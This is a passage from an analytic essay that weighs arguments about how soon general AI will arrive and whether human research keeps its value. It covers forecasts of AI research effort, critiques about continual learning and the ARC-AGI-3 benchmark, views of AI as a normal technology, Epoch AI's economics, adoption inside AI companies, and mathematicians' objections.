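Critics object that the comparison between AI and people is uneven. The AI figure includes faster computers and better methods, while the human figure mostly counts researchers, even though their tools also improve every year. They are right, but correcting for this changes little if AI effort really grows 25-fold. If better tools doubled every person's output each year, which is a very generous assumption, AI would overtake people after 22 months instead of 17. The correction matters more in the cautious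 scenario, where AI would overtake people after just over five years instead of about three.

The critics are on stronger ground when they question whether the trends will last. Many technologies improve quickly and then slow down, as happened with the cost of reading genomes. The trends also depend on one another, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if better methods stopped arriving. MacAskill and Moorhouse anticipate this objection and argue that total research effort would still grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. Their conclusion holds under a large slowdown, but not one that large. Taken literally, it would mean growth of 24% a year. AI would then need 26 years to overtake people (last row of the table), which is long enough for most of a scientific career.

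Critics also doubt that AI improving its own software would keep progress accelerating, because the evidence comes from a few narrow areas such as computer vision. But only the faster scenarios depend on such acceleration, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give it only about an even chance. In 2025 critics could say that AI had done little important science apart from predicting protein structures, but its results in mathematics have since made that untrue.

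The weakest part of the argument is probably how it counts researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers, and admit that others may disagree. A million copies of one model could easily produce the same good idea and share the same blind spot. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the chess champion Garry Kasparov's 1999 win over a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on their moves, to show that one very able mind can be worth a vast number of others. The game also suggests that copies of a model that isn't quite good enough for a problem may achieve very little, however many there are.

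The growth argument is strong if models are already as good as the best researchers, or keep getting better as their numbers grow. AI would then soon do most of the world's research, even at growth rates well below the 2025 trend.

### From better machines to unnecessary people

Even if AI does most of the research, people may still be useful for the rest. Economists' standard reason for expecting this is comparative advantage. Someone who is worse at every task can still add to total output by doing the task where they are least far behind, because this frees the better worker for something else.

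Imagine a laboratory with one AI system and one scientist. The laboratory needs data analyses and reviews of earlier studies.

| | Analyses in a day | Reviews in a day |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 10 |
| Scientist | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better than the scientist at both analysis and review. Each review takes the AI a tenth of a day, in which it could do ten analyses. If the scientist does one review a day, the laboratory gets ten more analyses than it would with the AI alone. The scientist could have done only one analysis in that time. Human research is therefore not obsolete in the strongest sense of the word, since a person still improves the result.

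This depends on AI time being scarce, and it doesn't determine how much the scientist earns. If the AI system costs $2,000 a day and does a review for $200, the laboratory has no reason to pay the scientist more than that. Suppose better methods then cut the computing power the system needs by 90% each year. The price of an AI review falls to $20 after one year and $2 after two. The scientist still has a comparative advantage in reviewing, but can't live on what it pays. Farm horses were in a similar position once tractors became cheap. Most farmers stopped keeping them because the work they could still do was worth less than their feed.

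The price of AI work might fall more slowly than this. If demand for it grows, the rent for computing power could rise and cancel much of the saving. People's wages therefore depend partly on whether demand for AI work grows as fast as developers can supply it. This problem hardly comes up in ordinary trade between countries, because nobody can make ten million more workers in a year.

Working with people also takes time and equipment, which the example leaves out. If the AI needs more than a tenth of a day to brief the scientist and check the review, the laboratory does better without the scientist, even an unpaid one. The same can be true if the scientist occupies a microscope that a robot would use better. Even where comparative advantage keeps people in work, it needn't keep them in research, because they may be least far behind machines at nursing or teaching small children, and earn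 more there. Domingos expected unemployment to rise gradually and wages to fall in more and more professions, until a jobless majority voted for generous lifetime benefits.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that once AI makes thinking plentiful and experiments become the bottleneck, people might move into running experiments, perhaps with AI scientists as their managers, until robots can do that too. They would still be useful to research, but as technicians working on someone else's ideas. Those who want to do research for the sake of understanding would need someone to pay for it for that reason.

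Managing the machines may be a more lasting exception. The economist Patrick Francois argues that even if machines were better at every task, people would still have the important, almost political job of managing them. Good's condition about control leads to similar work. A machine might be better than any person at judging whether machines are under control, but people who don't yet trust it would need an independent way to check. It is unclear how much human research this would take. It could occupy a few thousand specialists for decades and still leave most of today's ten million researchers without work in science.

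## The case that today's methods cannot become general

The arguments so far assume that developers can reach general AI by improving today's models. Several prominent AI researchers doubt this. They say current models stop learning when training ends, need far more data than people do, and fail on problems unlike those they trained on. In their view, more data and computing power will make the models better at what they already do, but won't give them a person's ability to pick up almost any new skill.

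The objection is older than ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) collected published versions of it, and defined current methods as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". AI companies have since added reinforcement learning on checkable problems, long written reasoning, and software that lets models use tools, so the scope of the objection depends on which changes count as qualitatively new. Even if the critics are right about the methods of 2026, general AI could still arrive in 2029 if someone finds the missing idea in 2028.

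### Continual learning and sample efficiency

Continual learning means continuing to learn from experience without losing what you already know. Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, refers to how much data a system needs to reach a given level of performance. The computer scientist Kenneth Forbus compares it to fuel efficiency. Learning on the job requires both, because a new employee improves after a few corrections, and a system that needed ten thousand would be little use in an office even if its weights could change every night.

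In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel called continual learning a huge bottleneck. According to his summary, which Zvi reproduces in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, large companies had been slow to use AI because it was hard to get normal, humanlike work out of the models. Many people had instead blamed managers who were set in their ways.

Developers have tried three main ways around the problem. One is to lengthen the model's context window, which is the text it can take in at once. Models learn quickly from what is in the window, so a long enough one could hold a record of everything that has happened on the job. In July 2025 Patel thought this would cost too much, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025). In the standard design, a model compares every token with every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of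 the text's length. Going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion makes the text 500 times longer and requires $500^2 = 250{,}000$ times as many comparisons.

That calculation assumes the standard design, and developers have since found more efficient ones. In the 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the optimists' answer. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so perhaps developers only need a context window that holds six months of work.

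An agent can use less compute by writing down what it has learned and rereading it later, but it loses anything it didn't write down. A good plumber would have the same trouble writing down everything they know for a beginner.

The third way is to keep training the model. The same weights store everything the model has learned, so training it on a firm's accounting rules can make it worse at French. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If developers solved it, copies of one model could work as accountants, programmers and researchers at the same time and pool what they learned. Patel thought in 2025 that such a system would effectively be a superintelligence.

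Many people building the models accept that something is missing. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs another AI company, agreed with Patel in late 2025, while Amodei was more hopeful about a quick solution. In April 2026 Hassabis still listed continual learning, memory and consistency among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also expects general AI in two to three years, so he must think these problems will be solved soon.

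Patel made a good argument against early dates for general AI in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or Excel. He asked why the companies would train those skills into models in advance if the models were about to learn like people. But in 2026 he came to expect superintelligence by 2030.

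Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, changed his tone even faster. In October 2025 he said general AI was about a decade away, and gave the lack of continual learning as one reason. By December he was comparing the new coding agents to a powerful alien tool, as Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* In October 2026 he said AI could finish in weeks some work that would have taken very experienced professionals years. But Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* also quotes him as saying most professionals still see "only a modest uplift". His later statements describe what agents can do and don't give a new date for general AI.

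### LeCun and Sutton on learning from the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, still argues that language models will not lead to real intelligence. In July 2026 he said they are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but held to that view (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He repeated in September that they are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). LeCun left Meta after 12 years running its AI research and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs.

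LeCun wants to build world models, which predict what will happen in the physical world, such as where a cup will land if someone pushes it off a table. His design, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract description of what comes next, whereas a language model predicts the next word. The description can leave out details that nobody could predict, like the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

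He supports this with a calculation, which Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* sets out. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about 2 megabytes of visual information reach the child's brain every second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\ \text{MB} \approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

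LeCun rounds this to 100 terabytes. So the child has taken in more data than the model, nearly all of it visual.

This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that models need far more data than people. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of 20, and the model's 20 trillion tokens are around 70,000 times as much. Patel's 2026 essay puts the gap in sample efficiency during training at a factor of a million. But if visual data counts, the gap disappears or even reverses. Children blind from birth grow up to reason as well as anyone else, so visual data can't be essential. They do touch and move things, though, which fits LeCun's broader point about learning from the physical world.

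LeCun's objection seems strongest for robots and laboratory work, and weakest for mathematics, where AI has settled famous open problems without observing the physical world. If that continues, many mathematicians could have less to do even if LeCun is right that language models are a poor route to humanlike intelligence.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning, made a different argument in June 2026. He said that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work, and that ordinary generative AI can produce new ideas but can't tell which are good. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he considers systems with a way to test their output capable of "true discovery", including AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs, and the coding agent Claude Code. Such systems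 make up a large part of what the leading companies now build. His criticism still applies to work that no program can check, such as choosing which question a historian should ask next.

When Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in 2026, Sutton nevertheless called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needed fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. They aim to build an agent with a trillion parameters (adjustable weights) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

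The pair base their argument on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever a model learns in advance is an approximation that it has to keep correcting. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* also reports Sutton's view that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The hypothesis is a good reason to want continual learning in a business or a hospital, but it matters less for number theory, where the facts don't change.

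Sutton also says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues developed that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units so that it can go on learning. If he is right, one of the main obstacles to general AI may not last long, and general AI could arrive quite early even if his diagnosis of today's models is correct.

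### Chollet and the ARC-AGI benchmarks

François Chollet, an AI researcher, distinguishes skill from the ability to acquire skills. A program trained on millions of chess games has a skill, while a person who learns an unfamiliar board game in an afternoon shows the ability to acquire one. Developers can get a program to almost any level of skill with enough practice data, so Chollet thinks high scores on familiar kinds of tests are weak evidence of intelligence.

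His ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to measure the second thing. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that AI had effectively saturated both versions by March 2026, largely with the help of software built around the models.

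ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan a way to win. The games use no language and require no specialist knowledge. When Chollet (2026) introduced the benchmark in March, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their games and found that the models often identified what a single action did but misinterpreted the game as a whole. At that point the benchmark seemed to strongly support the critics.

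Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests under two conditions. In the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
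| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap between the columns bears on continual learning. Astra's weights stayed fixed in both conditions, so it could learn a new game almost perfectly without changing them, provided it kept its train of thought. It did much worse when it had to rely on notes. But these games are short, so they don't show that a preserved train of thought would be enough for six months in a new job. A person who has played thirty such games also gets better at the thirty-first.

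Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and acknowledges that it did not.

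The comparison calls for caution, partly because the earliest scores faced a stricter standard. Their human baseline was the second-best player, which ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says made luck too important. The stricter baseline can't account for most of the jump from under 1% to over 60%. The results also count only the experience Astra needed within a game, not the huge amount of data it had trained on beforehand.

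ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and doesn't think Astra qualifies. The foundation's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and it had warned at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of general AI. These caveats are fair, but the result should still count against the critics. Failure on unfamiliar problems was one of their main pieces of evidence, and models of broadly the same kind went from almost total failure to near-perfect scores within months.

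### Marcus on reliability

Astra's notes are also relevant to an older dispute. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable because they learn which things go together without learning why. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made this case in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. In an example from Shortform's summary, most children like cookies, but liking cookies doesn't make anyone a child. A system that confuses correlation with causation may do well until circumstances change. Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

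On ARC-AGI-3, Astra did some of this itself, writing down how the games worked as logical rules in its own compact notation and using them to plan. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver and then added programs for combat and moving guards. So a neural network can produce explicit rules when it needs them, at least in a small world where it can quickly test them.

Reliability is a harder problem on long tasks. If a task has $n$ steps and an AI gets each one right with probability $p$, it finishes without an error with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time.

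The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them. A coding agent runs its program, sees it fail and tries again, so it can finish a long task despite many mistakes. But an error in the design of a five-year medical study might not show up until year four. The reliability objection is therefore much stronger for research in which errors take a long time to show up. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that AI is still much weaker on messy real work than the best-known benchmarks suggest.

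### The AAAI survey

Critics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, as proof that most experts agree with them. In it, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI. The result appeared in a March 2025 report that 24 experienced researchers had been working on since the previous summer.

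The 475 respondents were not a random sample of people who build leading models. About 67% worked in academia and 19% in companies, and about a fifth were students, according to AAAI (2025). Just over half were in North America. They also chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about, and only 31% picked the one on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of considerably fewer than 475 people.

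The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that more than 60% of them also thought a system with humanlike reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. That differs sharply from how companies build AI. Academics have less to gain from optimism than company researchers do, which makes their view more credible, but most of them also see less of the unreleased work.

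The question specified no date, so someone could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected a new method to produce general AI by 2030. It is also hard to say whether events have proved the majority wrong, because companies changed their methods as well as scaling up their systems.

The report's list of weaknesses is easier to check. In early 2025 it included long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events, and causal reasoning. Planning has since improved greatly, as agents' success on day-long software tasks shows, but continual learning is still unsolved. Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters expected slower progress over that period than occurred, so a 2025 survey is a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

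### Can AI automate research without learning as people do?

Defenders of the timing claim can accept much of this and still expect general AI soon. They argue that poor sample efficiency matters less than it seems, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. Kokotajlo goes further and argues that automated researchers would find whatever is missing. Mowshowitz quotes a short version of this argument, which says that intelligence is partly the ability to patch the ways in which you are not intelligent.

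The argument that AI can speed up its own development has become harder to dismiss, since METR's best estimate is that AI had already caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI is much better at AI research than he had realized. He thinks the doubling rules out the strongest versions of the view that scarce computing power will hold back progress, though a shortage could still slow it later. He also points out that some improvements may work only in very large models, which would make them slow and expensive to find.

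Continual learning could be especially awkward for automated researchers to study, because checking whether a model has really learned from six months in a job may take six months. Patel describes a related difficulty in his 2026 essay. He argues that AI improves fastest at tasks that are "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a thousand copies can practice them at once in identical simulations. Programming can be practiced this way, but Amazon would detect and block bots that practiced shopping on its site. Patel thinks this helps explain why AI was slower to learn ordinary computer use. A lot of AI research is grindable, but a clinical trial or a season of fieldwork is not.

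So the critics' best remaining argument is about work with little data, slow feedback and no simulator. A fair test would be to give a model with fixed weights an unfamiliar job for six months, let it keep notes and use as long a context window as its developers like, and compare its improvement with a new employee's. If it kept up across many different jobs, continual learning in the critics' sense would be unnecessary. If models kept improving in mathematics and programming but barely improved at such jobs, despite far more computing power, the critics would be right about the method's limits. Their case would also be much stronger if AMI Labs or Oak Lab built a system that matched the leading models after training on a small fraction of the data.

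An easier test may come sooner, since Patel's guest Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam in 2027. Those games are far longer and more varied than the ones in ARC-AGI-3, so success would show that Astra's result was not limited to small puzzles. But Erdil puts full automation around 2040, so he evidently thinks an AI could learn all of those games and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

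## The case that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies

Someone can think today's methods are good enough for general AI and still expect the world to change slowly. On this view, AI resembles electricity, which engineers had mastered long before most factories made good use of it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI's effects to be about as large as the industrial revolution's but to take decades.

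### A speed limit at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to an economic effect into stages. Invention produces methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, people and firms adopt the products, and use spreads through society. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan revised the last part and added a stage he calls adaptation, in which organizations rebuild their work around the technology.

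| Stage | Example from software | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Models that write better code | Computing power, cost, researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | Coding agents | Reliability, the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | Engineers learning to work with agents | Habits, training, safety rules |
| Adaptation | Firms making their own software instead of buying it | Changes to organizations, jobs and laws |

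The last example is Narayanan's speculation. He expects adaptation to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software, where people adopted AI early.

Even invention has limits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. The limits on developing products are easier to see. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because the cars could not be allowed to learn by crashing repeatedly.

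Reliability is a problem for office work too. Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task. A business can give the first agent the tasks it does well, but someone has to check all of the second agent's work.

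Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

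Their main example of slow adaptation is electricity, which hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little at first because they replaced steam with electric power and left everything else as it was. The large gains came after they realized they could send power wherever they needed it, and rearranged whole factories around the production line. They also had to change how they hired and trained people.

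The history of earlier technologies is good evidence that some delay is normal, but weaker evidence of how long the delay will be for AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call the view "almost tautological". AI has to pass through products and users before it changes the economy, but that would be true whether it took three years or thirty. The estimate of decades comes from comparisons with electricity, computers and the internet, which may be poor guides to a technology that can help with its own adoption.

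### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a very capable machine would not necessarily have much control over events. They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains are much the same as they were 10,000 years ago, but people now have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they compare AI working alone with people who use AI, and expect the people to keep up.

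Narayanan and Kapoor accept that chess is an exception, since a player with a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves. But they think few real tasks are like chess. Elections, for instance, involve so much chance that trained forecasters may already predict them about as well as anyone could. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan's clearest example is the weather a year from now, which no forecaster could predict precisely, however intelligent, because weather is chaotic.

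In medicine the bottleneck is usually the clinical trial, which can need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Even if an AI designed the right molecule in an afternoon, patients would still have to wait for the trial. This is a good reason to doubt that general AI would cure most diseases within a year or two. But the wait would be just as long if an AI designed the study and analyzed the results, so it doesn't show that trials need human researchers. Mathematics has no trials to wait for, so chess may be a better guide than medicine to how quickly AI could advance there.

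AI's power also depends on what people allow it to do. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a careful analysis of the essay, reduces it to a prediction that there is no fast route to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to keep AI under close supervision even when it would be cheaper not to. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. That is plausible now but will become less so if the errors get rarer.

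### Epoch AI on research and ordinary work

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* reaches a related conclusion by examining the sources of economic growth. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, thinks most of the value will come from automating ordinary work, whereas Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all emphasize scientific progress when they describe what AI will do for people.

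Its argument starts with American output per hour of work, which grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that growth came from giving each worker more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra equipment and labor can't explain. Private companies' research and development contributed 0.2 points of this. Epoch AI estimates that public research contributed about the same, so the share of growth that came from research is

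$$\frac{0.2 + 0.2}{1.9} \approx 21\%$$

which Epoch AI rounds to 20%. Better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing ideas explain much of the rest of total factor productivity.

A company with a very capable AI would usually earn more by selling AI that does ordinary jobs than by using it to automate research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Epoch AI estimates that a 1% increase in labor raises output by about 0.6%, probably around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Even if research drove all growth in total factor productivity, which Epoch AI considers an unsupported assumption, the figure for research would rise only to about 0.3%. A company also captures only part of the value of its discoveries, because others copy them.

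Finally, Epoch AI expects several waves of automation to disrupt ordinary work before AI fully takes over research. It reviewed 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve tasks such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. An AI that could do the whole job could probably do most other jobs as well.

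These figures are good evidence about the past, but weaker evidence about the effects of a sudden abundance of research. An estimate of what 1% more research does is no guide to what a hundred times more would do. The task labels are also debatable, since an agent that can carry out a day-long software project might be able to plan a medical study. Mathematics has not followed the predicted order, since AI settled famous open problems while most routine office jobs still existed. Epoch AI's argument allows for this, because mathematics is nearly all abstract reasoning, but it means that some researchers could be among the first affected.

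Epoch AI also doubts that automating AI research alone would greatly accelerate AI progress, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. It points to American manufacturing, where economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital. A value below 1 means that neither can easily stand in for the other. Suppose the same number applied to researchers and computing power, and that the two were equally important at the start. Then a company with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed number of chips could speed up its progress by a factor of at most

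$$0.5^{-0.7/0.3} \approx 5$$

Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of this number for AI research. Even a fivefold speedup would fit five years of progress into one, which could greatly change a forecast without any intelligence explosion.

Epoch AI disputes the timing claim much less than Narayanan and Kapoor do. It expects AI eventually to outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work, and thinks the economy could then grow at least ten times faster than it does today. It advises people to plan for AI taking over jobs over "several years or even decades", though a change over several years would not be very gradual.

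### Revenue, GDP and jobs in late 2026

AI companies have sold much more than forecasters expected. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. According to Todd, it had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* projected that its leading company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Use at work also grew faster than expected. Most forecasters thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

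But Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson reached a similar conclusion about the United States in May. Economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

Observer (2026) cites Federal Reserve figures that put unemployment among new graduates at 5.7% in late 2025, compared with 4.4% for all workers, though the figures don't show how much of the gap AI caused. The payments company Block cut 40% of its staff, and its finance chief called cuts of this kind inevitable because of AI. In every case of layoffs blamed on AI that Narayanan's group examined, the company was under financial pressure, and he thinks AI was a convenient excuse.

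AI companies can have strong revenue while the economy looks ordinary. Sales of $100 billion a year are about 0.3% of American output, which is roughly $30 trillion, so these companies could beat their sales forecasts and still have little effect on GDP.

Defenders of the gradual view think AI is starting to follow a familiar pattern, in which firms buy a new technology years before they learn to use it well. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up only about a third of a software engineer's work before AI. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Even if AI did the coding and debugging instantly, an engineer could do at most 1.5 times as much work. Cheaper software also increases demand for software, and he points out that employment of software engineers has grown enormously as their tools have improved.

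His evidence on other jobs is less consistent. In 2026 he said that employment among translators had stayed roughly stable even though AI had translated nearly as well as people for about a decade. But the 2025 essay had listed translators among the few groups with substantial job losses.

People who expect general AI soon focus on how fast AI revenue is growing rather than on its current size. If sales tripled every year, $100 billion would become $2.7 trillion in three years, or about 9% of American output. On that path the economy would look normal until shortly before it changed visibly, so GDP and employment in 2026 can't do much to settle whether general AI will arrive in 2028 or 2050. The revenue figures are more informative. They are evidence against versions of the gradual view in which firms are slow even to start buying AI, but they don't show that the buyers have become much more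 productive. If revenue reaches trillions of dollars and employment still looks ordinary, Narayanan and Kapoor's case will be much stronger than it is now.

### Adoption inside AI companies

The research that could produce general AI takes place inside a few companies that adopt new tools almost at once, so slow adoption by hospitals, banks and law firms need not delay its arrival. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that until 2023 the company's staff wrote code much as people did at any other technology company. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit entire files. In January 2026, according to Observer, the head of Claude Code said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Perplexity were struggling to attract users to their public browsers with built-in agents.

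AI companies have several advantages in adopting AI. The people who develop a model can use it the same day and fix its faults themselves. They don't need a regulator's approval for each new tool, and many of their mistakes result only in a failed test. The loop that took self-driving cars two decades can therefore run much faster. Second Thoughts adds that general skills learned from coding might carry over to other work, and that a flexible enough AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas factories had to adapt to electricity. Thompson makes a similar contrast with cars, which changed the world but could not make themselves more powerful.

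Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception to gradual spread. They wrote in May 2026 that someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt it. An AI company that uses its own models for research hardly has to wait either.

They answer that AI affects the world through use, so its effects would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. Narayanan now says that the gradual view holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, and that people should take this possibility seriously. But he thinks a company could automate much of its research without producing humanlike AI, and could produce humanlike AI without quickly transforming the economy. This is a reasonable defense of his forecast about the economy, but it gives up most of the gradual view's case against the claim that general AI will arrive within years, because a system can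 exist for years before most firms use it well.

His estimate that coding is a third of the work may also not apply to AI companies. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which is more than the 1.5 his estimate implies if AI did all the coding and nothing else. Either coding takes up more of an AI researcher's time than of a typical engineer's, or AI is already helping with other parts of the job, or the 1.7 figure is too high.

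Slow adoption could still delay general AI by limiting funding. AI companies pay for chips with money from outside customers, or from investors who expect those customers to come. If firms found that agents weren't worth the cost, computing power would grow more slowly, and research would slow too. So far, revenue has grown fast enough to prevent this.

Unwritten knowledge may be a more lasting obstacle. Much of what experienced lawyers, doctors and laboratory staff know has never been written down, and privacy rules or trade secrets prevent AI companies from getting much of the rest. An AI that had taken over AI research might still lack this knowledge, so general AI could arrive some time later. The length of the delay depends on whether AI can learn continually, because otherwise developers would have to collect data for each profession separately.

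The gradual view is most convincing about research that depends on patients, fieldwork or new equipment. If general AI arrived in 2028, a long drug trial that began the next year might not produce results until the 2040s. Doctors would also have to run the trial for as long as regulators required a person to take responsibility for it. Mathematicians and machine learning researchers have much less protection, because nobody has to approve a proof or a new algorithm before other people can use it.

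## The case that human research keeps its value even if machines do it better

Mathematicians were among the first researchers who had to ask what their work would be for if machines did it better. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in the subject, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but said AI companies were harming the subject by pushing to solve them as a benchmark.

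People who think human research will keep its value give several reasons, often without distinguishing between them: the aim of research is human understanding, people must check and direct what machines do, doing research is good in itself, and societies should choose to keep people doing it. Some of these reasons depend on current weaknesses in AI that could disappear.

### Research for the sake of understanding

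According to the medalists, solving a famous problem used to be a sign that mathematicians had understood something new. Other people then studied the solution, simplified it and connected it to earlier work, until a student could learn it from a textbook. If AI produces correct answers faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems can keep rising without any gain in understanding. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, said dropping someone on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it.

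William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, had made the same case in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He wanted mathematicians to stop asking how they prove theorems and ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics. One of his examples was the theorem that four colors are enough for any map, which two mathematicians had proved in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Many of their colleagues disliked the proof. Thurston thought few of them doubted it and that they wanted to know why the theorem was true.

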